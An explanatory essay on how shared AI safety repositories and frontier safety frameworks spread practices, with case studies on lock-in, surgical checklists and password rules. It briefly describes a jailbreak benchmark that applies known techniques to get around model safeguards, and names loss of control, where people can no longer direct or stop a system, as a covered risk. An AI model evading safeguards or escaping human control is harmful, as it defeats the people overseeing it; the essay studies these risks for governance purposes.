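# How shared repositories of best practice spread AI safety norms and make them hard to change

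## What these repositories are and how they are kept

People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) usually draw their safety practices from collections that others maintain, such as templates for documenting a model, frameworks for managing risk, databases of past failures, and catalogs of testing tools. A repository, in this sense, is a maintained collection of safety practices, tools, templates or incidents that others consult and copy. Each item is an entry. The curator is the body that decides which entries to include, how to describe them, and when to revise or remove them.

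Developers, regulators and courts increasingly take their idea of responsible conduct from these collections. When everyone in a field copies from the same collection, the field may become safer, or people may stop looking for better practices. They may also copy the documents without changing how they work.

### Four kinds of repository

The best-known documentation template is the model card, a short structured document that states what an AI model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed it because developers had no standard way to report how a trained model performs. Errors in commercial systems, such as face detectors that missed darker-skinned faces, had come to light only after release, when the people affected complained. The proposed card runs to one or two pages and has nine sections:

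- model details (who built it, which version, under what license)
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors, meaning the groups, instruments and environments across which performance may vary
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The quantitative analyses are the most important part of the argument. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for each group and for combinations of groups, since a face detector can have a tolerable error rate for women and for darker-skinned people and still do badly on darker-skinned women. They filled in two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles and one for a model that detects toxic comments. They did not intend the set of sections to be complete, expected developers to tailor it, and conceded that developers might be unable to give details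 of the training data. Leading AI companies now publish a much longer safety report with each major model, usually called a system card. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,000 ordinary model cards to see how fully developers fill them in.

A framework covers a whole organization, whereas a model card covers one model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF, on January 26, 2023, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as voluntary. Congress had ordered the work in a 2020 statute. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency developed the text through a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The central part has four functions. Under "govern", an organization sets policies, roles and lines of accountability.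 Under "map", it works out what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could affect. It then tests and tracks the risks under "measure", and decides what to do about them under "manage".

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides each function into categories and subcategories; govern alone has six categories and nineteen subcategories. A typical subcategory, Measure 2.7, calls for "AI system security and resilience" to be "evaluated and documented" but names no test or pass mark. The omission is deliberate, since NIST writes that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and lets users choose among the categories according to their resources. A companion Playbook, also voluntary, offers more concrete suggestions.

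Incident databases collect failures. The AI Incident Database is modeled partly on the CVE program, a public list of software security flaws, and is meant to make similar incidents less likely to recur. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), it then held more than 750 incidents, supported by over 3,000 third-party reports. A report is a source, such as a news article or court filing, and an incident is the editors' short account of the event behind one or more reports.

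AI Incident Database's *Incident 1558* shows what such an account looks like. Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion containing numerous errors in its citations and legal statements in the US bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reported the firm's letter of April 18, which told the judge that the errors included AI "hallucinations", or material made up by a model. According to the database's summary, the firm also acknowledged that its own policies on AI use and citation review had not been followed. The entry also gives the date of the event (April 9, 2026), the editor's name, three attached reports, and the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. It lists the court, the opposing law firm and lawyers' clients as harmed. The developer field names no company,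 only the general class "Generative AI developers".

Tool catalogs list things that developers can pick up and use. One of the broadest is the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. It includes almost anything that helps, from program code to employee workshops, and divides its entries into technical, procedural and educational tools. On October 12, 2026, the catalog gained an entry for the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, from a consortium of companies and academics. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The benchmark applies known jailbreak techniques to prompts in eleven categories of hazard, compares the results with the model's behavior without the attack, and grades the system on how often it produces content it should not. Entries from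 the following weeks include a thirteen-point data protection checklist for companies in Qatar and an online directory that grades the security of connectors between AI agents and outside tools.

The four kinds overlap. NIST's subcategory Map 5.1 lists public incident reports among the evidence an organization can use to judge how likely a harm is, and NIST is a partner in the OECD's catalog.

### The curator's four decisions

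Every curator has to decide what to admit, how to describe it, when to revise it and when to remove it. Incident databases have had to explain their admission criteria most fully because, according to the AI Incident Database, "AI" has no clear definition comparable to aviation's definition of an accident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions to answer: whether there is a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether that system helped cause the event, whether harm followed or nearly followed, and whether the evidence is adequate.

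The answers exclude much that a safety engineer might want to see. If a robot moves dangerously, the event counts as a near harm when a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because a safeguard worked. The database also excludes made-up citations in a private draft and, as a rule, failures that occur only in testing. Readers can therefore learn how systems have gone wrong in use, but much less about which safeguards worked. This scope is reasonable for an incident collection, but a different curator could have chosen another.

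NIST decides on admission by drafting and consulting, and the OECD by taking submissions and adding software that is already popular with programmers.

The law firm's motion shows how much description, seemingly the least important of the four decisions, can change. The OECD also runs an automated monitor that gathers news reports of AI incidents, and its *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026) covers the same event in a summary marked as AI-generated. The headline presents the apology as the event. The summary mentions a review of the firm's internal processes and ends with concerns about the reliability of AI in legal practice. It omits that the firm already had policies for this situation and that its people had not followed them, which the AI Incident Database's editor put in the second sentence. Neither account is wrong, but a law firm would probably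 worry about the tool after reading only the OECD's account and about its own staff after reading only the database's.

Smaller editorial choices also affect what people can find in the database. Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to guess who developed a model when no source names the developer. This is fair to the companies, but it also means that a search for failures of one company's models will not return Incident 1558, because no source named the developer of the model the lawyers used.

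NIST calls its framework a "living document" and is now rewriting it. The incident editors change a description only when new facts alter the essential event, the harm or the part that AI played; otherwise they attach the later news as a further report. The second version of the guide, dated October 1, 2026, expanded the standard labels for AI agents and coding assistants, among others. Editors apply new labels to old records mainly through planned audits. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that merging or renaming labels can change the totals even when nothing has changed in the world.

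Nobody can revise the model card as a whole. The 2018 paper is fixed, and each organization that distributes a template maintains its own copy. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models, issued an updated template in 2022, other organizations' templates did not automatically change.

Each repository loses material for different reasons. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved in an incident, the editors may reclassify or remove the record. The OECD drops a tool that goes two years without an update, although age is weak evidence of whether a tool works. NIST can leave a passage out of the next edition. The model card loses sections when individual adopters omit them. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), a proposal to fit such cards to European law, dropped the material on data in favor of a separate data card.

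| Repository | Who decides what goes in | Is use voluntary? |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Mitchell and colleagues at first; now whoever distributes a template | Yes, unless a buyer, a platform or another framework makes it a condition |
| NIST AI RMF | NIST, after public comment | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Its editors, from open submissions | Yes, though a company can appear in a record without taking part |
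| OECD catalog | The OECD Secretariat, from submissions and an automated search for popular software | Yes |

### From paper to law

On their own terms, then, all four are optional. The pressure to use them comes from what other people do with the entries afterwards, and the model card is a convenient case to follow. It began as a research paper. Organizations that advise on good practice then listed something like it; the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, has its own *Suggested Documentation Sections for Models*. Next it became a software default. Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* announced a template inside the company's programming library, together with a tool for people who do not program, and mlr3fairness, a package for the statistical language R, supplies the paper's sections and prompts ready to fill in. After that come mappings, in which one framework adopts or cross-references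 the contents of another: *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for judging how open a model is, includes the model card as one of its components, and NIST publishes "crosswalks" between its framework and others. Purchasing is a further step, when a customer asks a supplier for the document as a condition of sale. Law and official supervision come last. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* set the card beside the documentation duties in the European Union's AI Act while that law was still a draft. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for AI with sections on testing, documentation and the risks of outside vendors, so that a bank has reason to ask its own suppliers for papers of this kind. (The OCC writes "Super Intelligence" where others write AI. As NIST's *Information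 Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page notes, an executive order of September 29, 2026 introduced the term.)

Few practices go through every stage, and some skip stages. The catalog has entries that start from legal requirements. One, added in October 2026, links obligations under the EU's AI Act to the evidence an auditor would expect, and another helps developers keep records under South Korea's AI Basic Act.

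An entry changes unevenly as it passes through these stages. The R template follows the paper's wording so closely that its prompt on factors still refers the user to others "listed in Section 4.3", which is a section of the paper, not the template. The Model Openness Framework rewrote the list of contents, adding risks and mitigations, and made one part of the practice firmer than the rest. In such documents, "must" usually marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under this framework, a model card *must* carry an open license, which is the easiest part to check, but only *should* cover intended uses, evaluation and risks. One example does not establish a pattern, but this is the sort of change to look for when a suggestion becomes an obligation.

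Norms, rules and technical standards are different kinds of obligation, though people often use the words loosely. A norm is a shared expectation among peers, who think less of you or buy from someone else if you ignore it. A rule comes from an authority that can punish a breach. A technical standard is a specification exact enough for two independent testers to check the same product and reach the same answer, and it binds nobody until a contract or statute refers to it. Measure 2.7 is too open to be a technical standard, whereas the jailbreak benchmark, with its set techniques and grades, comes much closer. Publishing a model card is in most places a norm. Mitchell and colleagues hoped it would spread in roughly that way, because once reporting became usual, people choosing a model could compare the cards and developers would have a reason to supply them.

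### Three views of what curation does

The disagreement about repositories depends partly on the term "minimum practice", which means the least that developers in a field actually do. A repository could raise this minimum even if the most careful companies learned nothing from it, or it could help those companies and leave the minimum unchanged.

Lock-in occurs when a method stays in use because others already use it, even though a better one is available. Suppose every large customer asks for scores on the same jailbreak test. If researchers then find a more informative test, every developer still has good reason to keep reporting the old score, even if no one believes the old test is better.

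Decoupling means adopting a practice on paper while daily work goes on as before. Sullivan & Cromwell would be decoupling if it kept its policy for clients and courts to see while its lawyers habitually worked without it. The firm's lapse is not enough to show this, because a policy that lawyers usually follow can still fail once.

The first view is that curation raises the minimum standard. A listed practice is easy to copy and awkward to refuse, so the developers who would otherwise have done the least do more.

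Others argue that curation makes early, weak methods hard to replace. The methods that curators list first gain users, software and legal references, and a later, better method has to displace all of these at once.

The remaining view is that curation mostly changes documents. Developers produce the card, policy or mapping that others expect to see, but the work behind it stays much the same.

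## The case that curation raises the minimum standard of practice

Most people who maintain repositories hope to raise the minimum standard of practice. NIST wrote its framework to give organizations of every size a common language for risk, so that a company with no safety staff would have somewhere to start. The OECD offers its catalog as a place to find and compare tools that other developers already use. Partnership on AI brought together companies, academics and civil society groups to work out shared protocols for large models.

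Researchers who survey experts about best practice also aim to raise the minimum standard. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) describe four steps: companies try out different practices, some of these become recognized best practice, standards bodies draw on them, and legislators turn the standards into law. They acknowledge that the steps often happen at the same time.

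### Why laggards might follow a list

The simplest argument is that a repository makes it easier for developers to find out what to do. Suppose a company of fifteen people wants to check a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Without a repository, someone has to read the research, work out which tests matter, and guess what a customer or regulator would accept. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reduces this work. Its *Published company policies* collects what developers have written and offers sample frameworks, including one for companies whose models are behind the most advanced. METR describes the samples as illustrations, not recommendations. This kind of resource helps developers who are willing but short of time, but not those who don't care.

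Shared terms make it easier to compare developers. A company that says it "tested for safety" could mean almost anything. But if it names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger protection, outsiders can ask whether the model reached the threshold and what the company did about it. Companies label these thresholds differently, but the idea is similar enough for researchers to compare their documents.

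Comparing companies also shows which safety practices each one lacks, even to people with no technical training. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators and identifies those without a published safety framework, so a journalist or a customer can ask why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that once one company has committed to a measure, its competitors will find it hard to call it impractical.

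Ready-made tools may matter more than any of this. The standard example is HTTPS, the encrypted form of the protocol that carries web pages. To use it, a website needs a certificate, a file that proves the site's identity to a visitor's browser. For years certificates cost money and had to be installed manually, and small sites mostly ignored the advice to encrypt. In late 2015 Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, began to issue free certificates through software that installs and renews them automatically. Let's Encrypt reports that the encrypted share of page loads worldwide rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020. Free certificates were not the only cause, since Google's Chrome browser began to mark unencrypted pages as "not secure" in July 2018. The closest equivalent in AI is Hugging Face's built-in template for model cards, but the comparison is imperfect because browsers check a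 site's certificate on every visit, whereas a model runs just as well with a half-empty card.

### Five developers and a list of four practices

None of these mechanisms guarantees that a field becomes safer overall. For example, five developers might carry out 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9 safety practices, and a curator might publish a list of four.

| Outcome | Practices per developer | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
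| Before the list | 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Laggards rise to the list, leaders stay put | 4, 4, 4, 6, 9 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Laggards rise, leaders slip halfway to the list | 4, 4, 4, 5, 6.5 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Everyone settles at the list | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The minimum rises from 1 to 4 in all three outcomes, so someone who measured only the minimum would call each one a success. The laggards together gain six practices and the leaders have seven to lose, so on a simple count the leaders have to relax almost completely before the mean falls.

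A simple count is probably the wrong measure for AI, because the companies that do the most for safety also tend to build the models that could do the most harm. Suppose the nine-practice developer accounts for half of the possible harm, the six-practice developer for a fifth, and the other three for a tenth each. The weighted mean then starts at 6.3. It rises to 6.9 if only the laggards move up to the list, but drops to 5.45 if the leaders also slip halfway to it, and to 4.0 if everyone settles there. These weights are invented, but anyone who defends curation on these grounds needs evidence about what both leaders and laggards do.

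### How frontier safety frameworks spread

The best evidence from AI concerns frontier safety frameworks. These are companies' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. No company had one at the start of 2023.

A few months before the first framework appeared, Schuett and colleagues asked experts what developers should do. Between April 26 and May 8, 2023, they invited 92 people from AI companies, academia and civil society to rate 50 statements, and 51 replied. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average rating was 1.39. A majority agreed with every practice but one. For each of seven practices, 98% of respondents agreed, including tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessment before release, and third-party model audits.

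Respondents from AI companies were more supportive than academics, with an average rating of 1.54 compared with 1.16. Support was weakest for practices that would slow a company down or open it to rivals, such as notifying other labs (0.4), avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6) and letting other labs scrutinize its work (0.7).

These figures are weaker evidence of a norm than they look. The researchers chose respondents partly for their availability, took many of the statements from what companies already did or planned, and asked only whether companies *should* do these things, without raising the tradeoffs. An informed group could evidently recognize good practice in a list, but the results don't show whether any company would follow it.

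Anthropic published the first framework, which it called a Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. METR had introduced the general idea earlier that year. Anthropic committed to put a given set of safeguards in place if a model passed a given level of capability, and to pause if it could not do so in time. On October 27 the UK government, about to host the first international summit on AI safety, published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a list of nine kinds of practice that begins with "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind dates the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework to May 17, 2024.

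Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined them later. When METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the existing policies, only three of the sixteen companies had one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an update from that December, had twelve policies to compare.

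METR sorted the contents of the twelve policies into nine elements. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give a timetable for testing, and nine state conditions for halting a release. Eight state conditions for halting development itself. Only seven commit to testing hard enough to bring out a model's full abilities, without which a reassuring result is weak evidence that the model is safe.

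The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, put much of this into much more exact language. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models, who must give the EU's AI Office a framework. Measure 4.1 requires them to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. To meet that last requirement, a company has to decide in advance what would worry it, an idea Anthropic adopted voluntarily in 2023.

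Strictly speaking, these lists have not raised the minimum, although the share of developers that publish something has clearly risen. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not published a framework. IBM had only summarized its existing governance, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai to publish full frameworks. Some of these developers may do more than they publish, but the least that a major developer publishes on this subject is still nothing, as it was in early 2023.

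The frameworks they publish are also thin. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best provision from any of the twelve for each criterion.

That figure is a fairly good argument for curation, because a company could nearly triple the median score by adopting text that already exists. But the gain would be uneven. On governance (who decides, who can object, who audits), the best available provisions score 75%, against a median of 20%. On analyzing and evaluating risk, they score only 28%, against a median of 17%. A repository can spread existing audit clauses, but not methods of risk analysis that nobody has worked out yet.

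### What the 2026 versions keep, add and weaken

The frameworks have changed a good deal since METR's comparison, and several now cover more risks. Meta's first framework dealt with cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop a system. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the old thresholds for severe harm and adds lower ones for harm that is significant but not yet severe. It also raises the security standard for models that people could misuse. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes both changes but criticizes Google for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

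Anthropic made the largest revision. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 24, 2026, introduced Risk Reports, which the company will publish every three to six months, and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals on which it will grade itself (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, the company kept all its existing safeguards, the officer who oversees the policy, and the channel for staff to report violations anonymously. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards where these work better and cost about the same. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, keeps the roadmap and the reports.

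Promises to stop training or deploying dangerous models have become weaker. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped this language. It also turned a demanding standard of protection against theft by states into a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic no longer promises to meet alone. Anthropic argues that a company that stops while others continue merely lets them take the lead.

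OpenAI had already moved in the same direction. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. Google's version 3.1 lets the company consider comparable models with few safeguards when judging how much risk its own release adds. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

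In the worked example, leaders relax because the list requires less than they already do. Here the cause seems to be different. METR's nine elements include conditions for halting development, and in December 2025 METR found them in the policies of all four companies. The leaders have therefore retreated from something on the list, and they mostly cite their competitors as the reason. Curation may be able to spread a practice that is easy to adopt, but it has not held companies to one that could make them fall behind. Williams and Freund also worry that companies will copy weaker commitments. Many modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and some may now take its revision as permission to lower their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

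Companies' conduct has only partly followed their written policies. At the end of November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, rated a model as Critical for cybersecurity for the first time, which required stronger safeguards under a threshold the company had written down in advance. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the company was revising the framework itself, so the rule that triggered the safeguards may be changed or dropped.

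### Did the lists cause the spread?

Anthropic thinks its policy led other companies to write their own. In its review of the policy, it writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That is a little generous, since OpenAI took three months and Google eight, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so. But Google provides some independent support. In a footnote to its current framework, it cites the UK's list, METR's collection, and the policy pages of Anthropic and OpenAI as part of the discussion that informed the document. Google's staff had evidently consulted the repositories, which explains some of the framework's content but not why Google wrote one at all.

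Government pressure explains the timing better. The UK had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its 2023 summit. Nine of the twelve companies in METR's comparison published after the Seoul promise, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Meta wrote that its framework was in line with the commitments it had signed. A good template alone would have given companies no reason to publish so close together. Pressure was not enough either, since eight of the twenty signatories missed the deadline and had still published nothing suitable ten months later. Comparing signatories with companies outside the agreement does not help much, because companies that sign a public promise are likely to be those already inclined to keep it.

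People also carried the idea between organizations. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the basic concept in 2023, later joined Anthropic, and led the development of version 3.0. In a field this small, two documents can resemble each other because the same few people contributed to both, even if no one consulted a repository.

One episode distinguishes between these explanations better than the overall timeline does. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it removed manipulation from the risks the framework covers and said it would handle the problem through its terms of service and by monitoring use. In May 2026, it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices fit emerging legal requirements, including California's law on frontier AI and the EU Code. The document's risk tiers are cyber offense, weapons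 of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the same four risks that the Code specifies. Neither a change of staff nor a vague wish to please governments explains very well why OpenAI deliberately dropped manipulation and then restored it in a document written with the Code in mind.

A statute backs the Code, and OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work, so it is unclear how much the new category changed what the company tests. On the evidence so far, governments mostly determined when companies published, and the lists and earlier policies shaped what the companies wrote.

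Companies also influence the lists. CSIS, a Washington research institute, compared state and international rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the US state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding failed. This fits the route Schuett and colleagues described, but it also means legislators may write into law whatever the leading companies have settled for. Those companies may soon do more of the curating themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

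### The surgical checklist

No one has yet measured whether AI developers that adopt a shared list cause less harm. Surgeons have tried to answer the equivalent question, but two large studies of nearly the same list produced very different results.

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which a surgical team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested it in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

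The detailed results are encouraging about the minimum standard, because deaths fell most where the rate had been highest. At the four sites in lower-income countries, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. At the four richer sites they fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be chance. Teams also became more likely to complete a set of six basic safety steps, doing so for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% afterwards.

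Ontario then introduced surgical checklists across the province and from July 2010 required hospitals to report publicly how often they used them. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, even though the hospitals reported using the checklist in well over 90% of operations. The results are consistent with a fall in deaths of up to about a fifth, but not with anything close to the halving in the earlier study.

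Part of the gap may come from the earlier study's design. It had no comparison group, and staff knew researchers were watching, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Ontario's hospitals also started from a lower death rate, so had less room to improve. Three months may be too short for a new habit to show up in the results.

How hospitals introduced the checklist probably matters most. In the eight-hospital study, each site had a local team that trained staff, and data collectors followed the patients. Ontario required hospitals to report compliance but not to train teams in any particular way. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario results that the checklist most likely failed there because many teams had not really used it. Teams could tick every box without having the conversation the checklist was meant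 to prompt.

Frontier safety frameworks so far look more like the Ontario rollout than the eight-hospital study. Companies publish a document and mostly report on their own compliance. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve frameworks zero for internal audit.

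## The case that curation fixes early methods in place

Even a list that everyone follows sincerely can do harm if its methods are weak. Curators often have to list a method before anyone has tested it thoroughly, and it may stay in use after better evidence arrives. In the 1980s, the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how people who each choose sensibly can all end up using the worse of two methods, and much of his argument applies to safety practices.

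### How an early lead can last

Many methods become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. When another developer adopts a jailbreak test, for example, programmers have more reason to improve the software, auditors have more reason to learn the procedure, and others have one more result to compare with their own. Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that under such conditions an economy can settle on a method that is not the best available, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily shift it to a better one.

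Suppose that method A is worth 10 to its first adopter, plus 1 for each earlier adopter. Method B is worth only 4 at first, but gains 3 for each earlier adopter. (The starting values are Arthur's, and the growth rates are simplified.)

| Earlier adopters of the same method | Value of A to the next adopter | Value of B to the next adopter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 |
| 10 | 20 | 34 |
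| 49 | 59 | 151 |
| **Total for 50 adopters** | **1,725** | **3,875** |

The first newcomer compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and picks A. The next also picks A, because A now offers 11 and B, which nobody has used, still offers 4. Each later newcomer has a stronger reason to pick A. Fifty adopters therefore get a total of 1,725, when B would have given them 3,875. B would have been the better choice from the fifth adopter onward, but nobody starts using it because the first person to do so would have to give up at least 6.

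In this example A at least starts out better. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, also considered what happens when people disagree about which method is better. For example, half of all developers might prefer A by 6 and half prefer B by 6, with each adopter adding 2 to the value of their chosen method for everyone who arrives later. If developers arrive in random order, at first they all pick their own favorite, and A's lead over B goes up or down by one at random. Once either method is four adopters ahead, its lead is worth 8, which outweighs the other group's preference of 6, and everyone picks it from then on. Someone who looked at the result afterwards might well assume that the better method had won, even though a few early arrivals had decided the outcome.

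### What a curator could change

Newcomers reject B because nobody has used it, so a curator could pay a few developers to try it. Each payment would have to cover what the developer gives up by not choosing A, and the curator could stop paying once the next newcomer would do at least as well with B as with A.

| Developers already using A | Trials of B to pay for | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9 |
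| 20 | 9 | 126 |
| 50 | 19 | 551 |

Before anyone has adopted A, the curator can spend 9 and gain 2,150 for the first 50 adopters. The spending required rises steeply as people adopt A, which is a reason to run trials before publishing a list. But at that early stage the curator doesn't know how good B will become, so it would probably have to sponsor several candidates, some of which would turn out to be useless.

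An expiry date is another option, but its effect is limited. Suppose A's listing lapses after 50 adoptions, and A loses everything it gained from being common. The next newcomer still picks A, because the comparison is again 10 to 4, but paying for trials of B costs 9 instead of 551. In practice, the software and trained auditors would remain after the listing lapsed, so the cost would be somewhere between those two figures.

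A curator can also make results from the two methods comparable. *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer's survey of the economics, argues that competition between incompatible networks tends to produce a single winner, after which newcomers find it hard to enter, and favors policies that promote compatibility. In the example, a conversion table could let a user of B compare results with every earlier user of A and get the same benefit of 1 from each. B would then start only 6 behind however many people use A, and the loss from the trials would still be 9 after 50 adoptions. Not every pair of safety tests can be converted this way, since a better test may measure something the older one misses.

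### Popularity as an admission rule

Some curators admit methods partly because they are already popular. The OECD's catalog automatically adds software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The OECD says it retrieves only projects that rank high for stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, and forks, which are copies that other programmers make to work on. The catalog's page gives the cutoff as the 99th percentile in one passage and as the 90th percentile for each of the OECD's AI principles in another. Out of 1,000 eligible projects, the first cutoff would admit about 10 and the second about 100.

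A project can collect thousands of stars without anyone having checked whether it makes an AI system safer. The OECD says its secretariat vets submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but it also states in its disclosures that it does not independently verify what third parties submit and that a listing is not an endorsement. A buyer who finds a tool under the OECD's name may never read those disclosures.

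Popular projects therefore get listed. If a listing also makes a project more popular, the catalog would amplify early leads in the way Arthur described. To find out, a researcher could compare projects just above the cutoff with projects just below it, before and after the OECD lists the first group. The two groups should be similar in most other respects, so if the listed projects grew faster, the listing would be the likely cause. Growth among the listed projects alone would not be enough evidence, because popular projects tend to keep growing anyway. Downloads, visits from the catalog and mentions in purchasing documents would be better measures than stars, which take little effort to give.

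The catalog's page includes no such comparison, and to make one, a researcher would first need to know which cutoff the OECD applies. The effect is probably small for the best-known projects, since programmers can find them without the OECD's help. It could be larger where officials or purchasing departments treat the catalog as a shortlist.

### Forty years of password rules

Password guidance provides a longer record. NIST, which also maintains the AI RMF, publishes the US government's version. Between 1985 and 2025, the agency and its predecessor went from encouraging to forbidding requirements that people change their passwords regularly or mix different kinds of characters.

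The rule about regular changes came first. In *Password Usage* (1985), a standard for federal agencies, the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, gave passwords a maximum lifetime of one year. The Bureau reasoned that a thief may have a password without the owner knowing, and that the stolen password becomes useless once the owner picks a new one that is "totally independent" of it. This is correct, but the benefit depends on how people pick new passwords, and the Bureau offered no data on that. Branstad and Gallegos, in *Auditing Password Usage*, soon showed auditors how to check an organization against the standard. By July 2004, a post on the Security Basics mailing list quoted NIST guidance telling organizations to require special characters and periodic changes.

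NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, first published in June 2004 and updated in April 2006, sets out the reasoning about mixed characters. It estimates, in bits, how hard a password is to guess, with each extra bit doubling the number of guesses. The first character counts for 4 bits, the next seven for 2 bits each, and the ninth to the twentieth for 1.5 bits each. A rule that requires both capitals and non-alphabetic characters adds 6 bits to the estimate, which multiplies the number of guesses by 64.

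NIST acknowledged how little evidence it had, writing that "we do not have much data" on the passwords people choose under particular rules and calling its method a "very rough rule of thumb". It had wanted to study real passwords, but system administrators were reluctant to share them. It based the values for each character on experiments in which the mathematician Claude Shannon had asked people to guess the next letter of an English text. It also predicted that people would put the capital at the start and the symbol at the end.

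This method gives "Password1!" 27 bits, with 21 for its ten characters and 6 for satisfying the character rule. That corresponds to about 134 million guesses, but an attacker would try this password almost immediately. NIST also described a separate dictionary check, which should have rejected it, but a site that imposed only the character rule would have accepted it.

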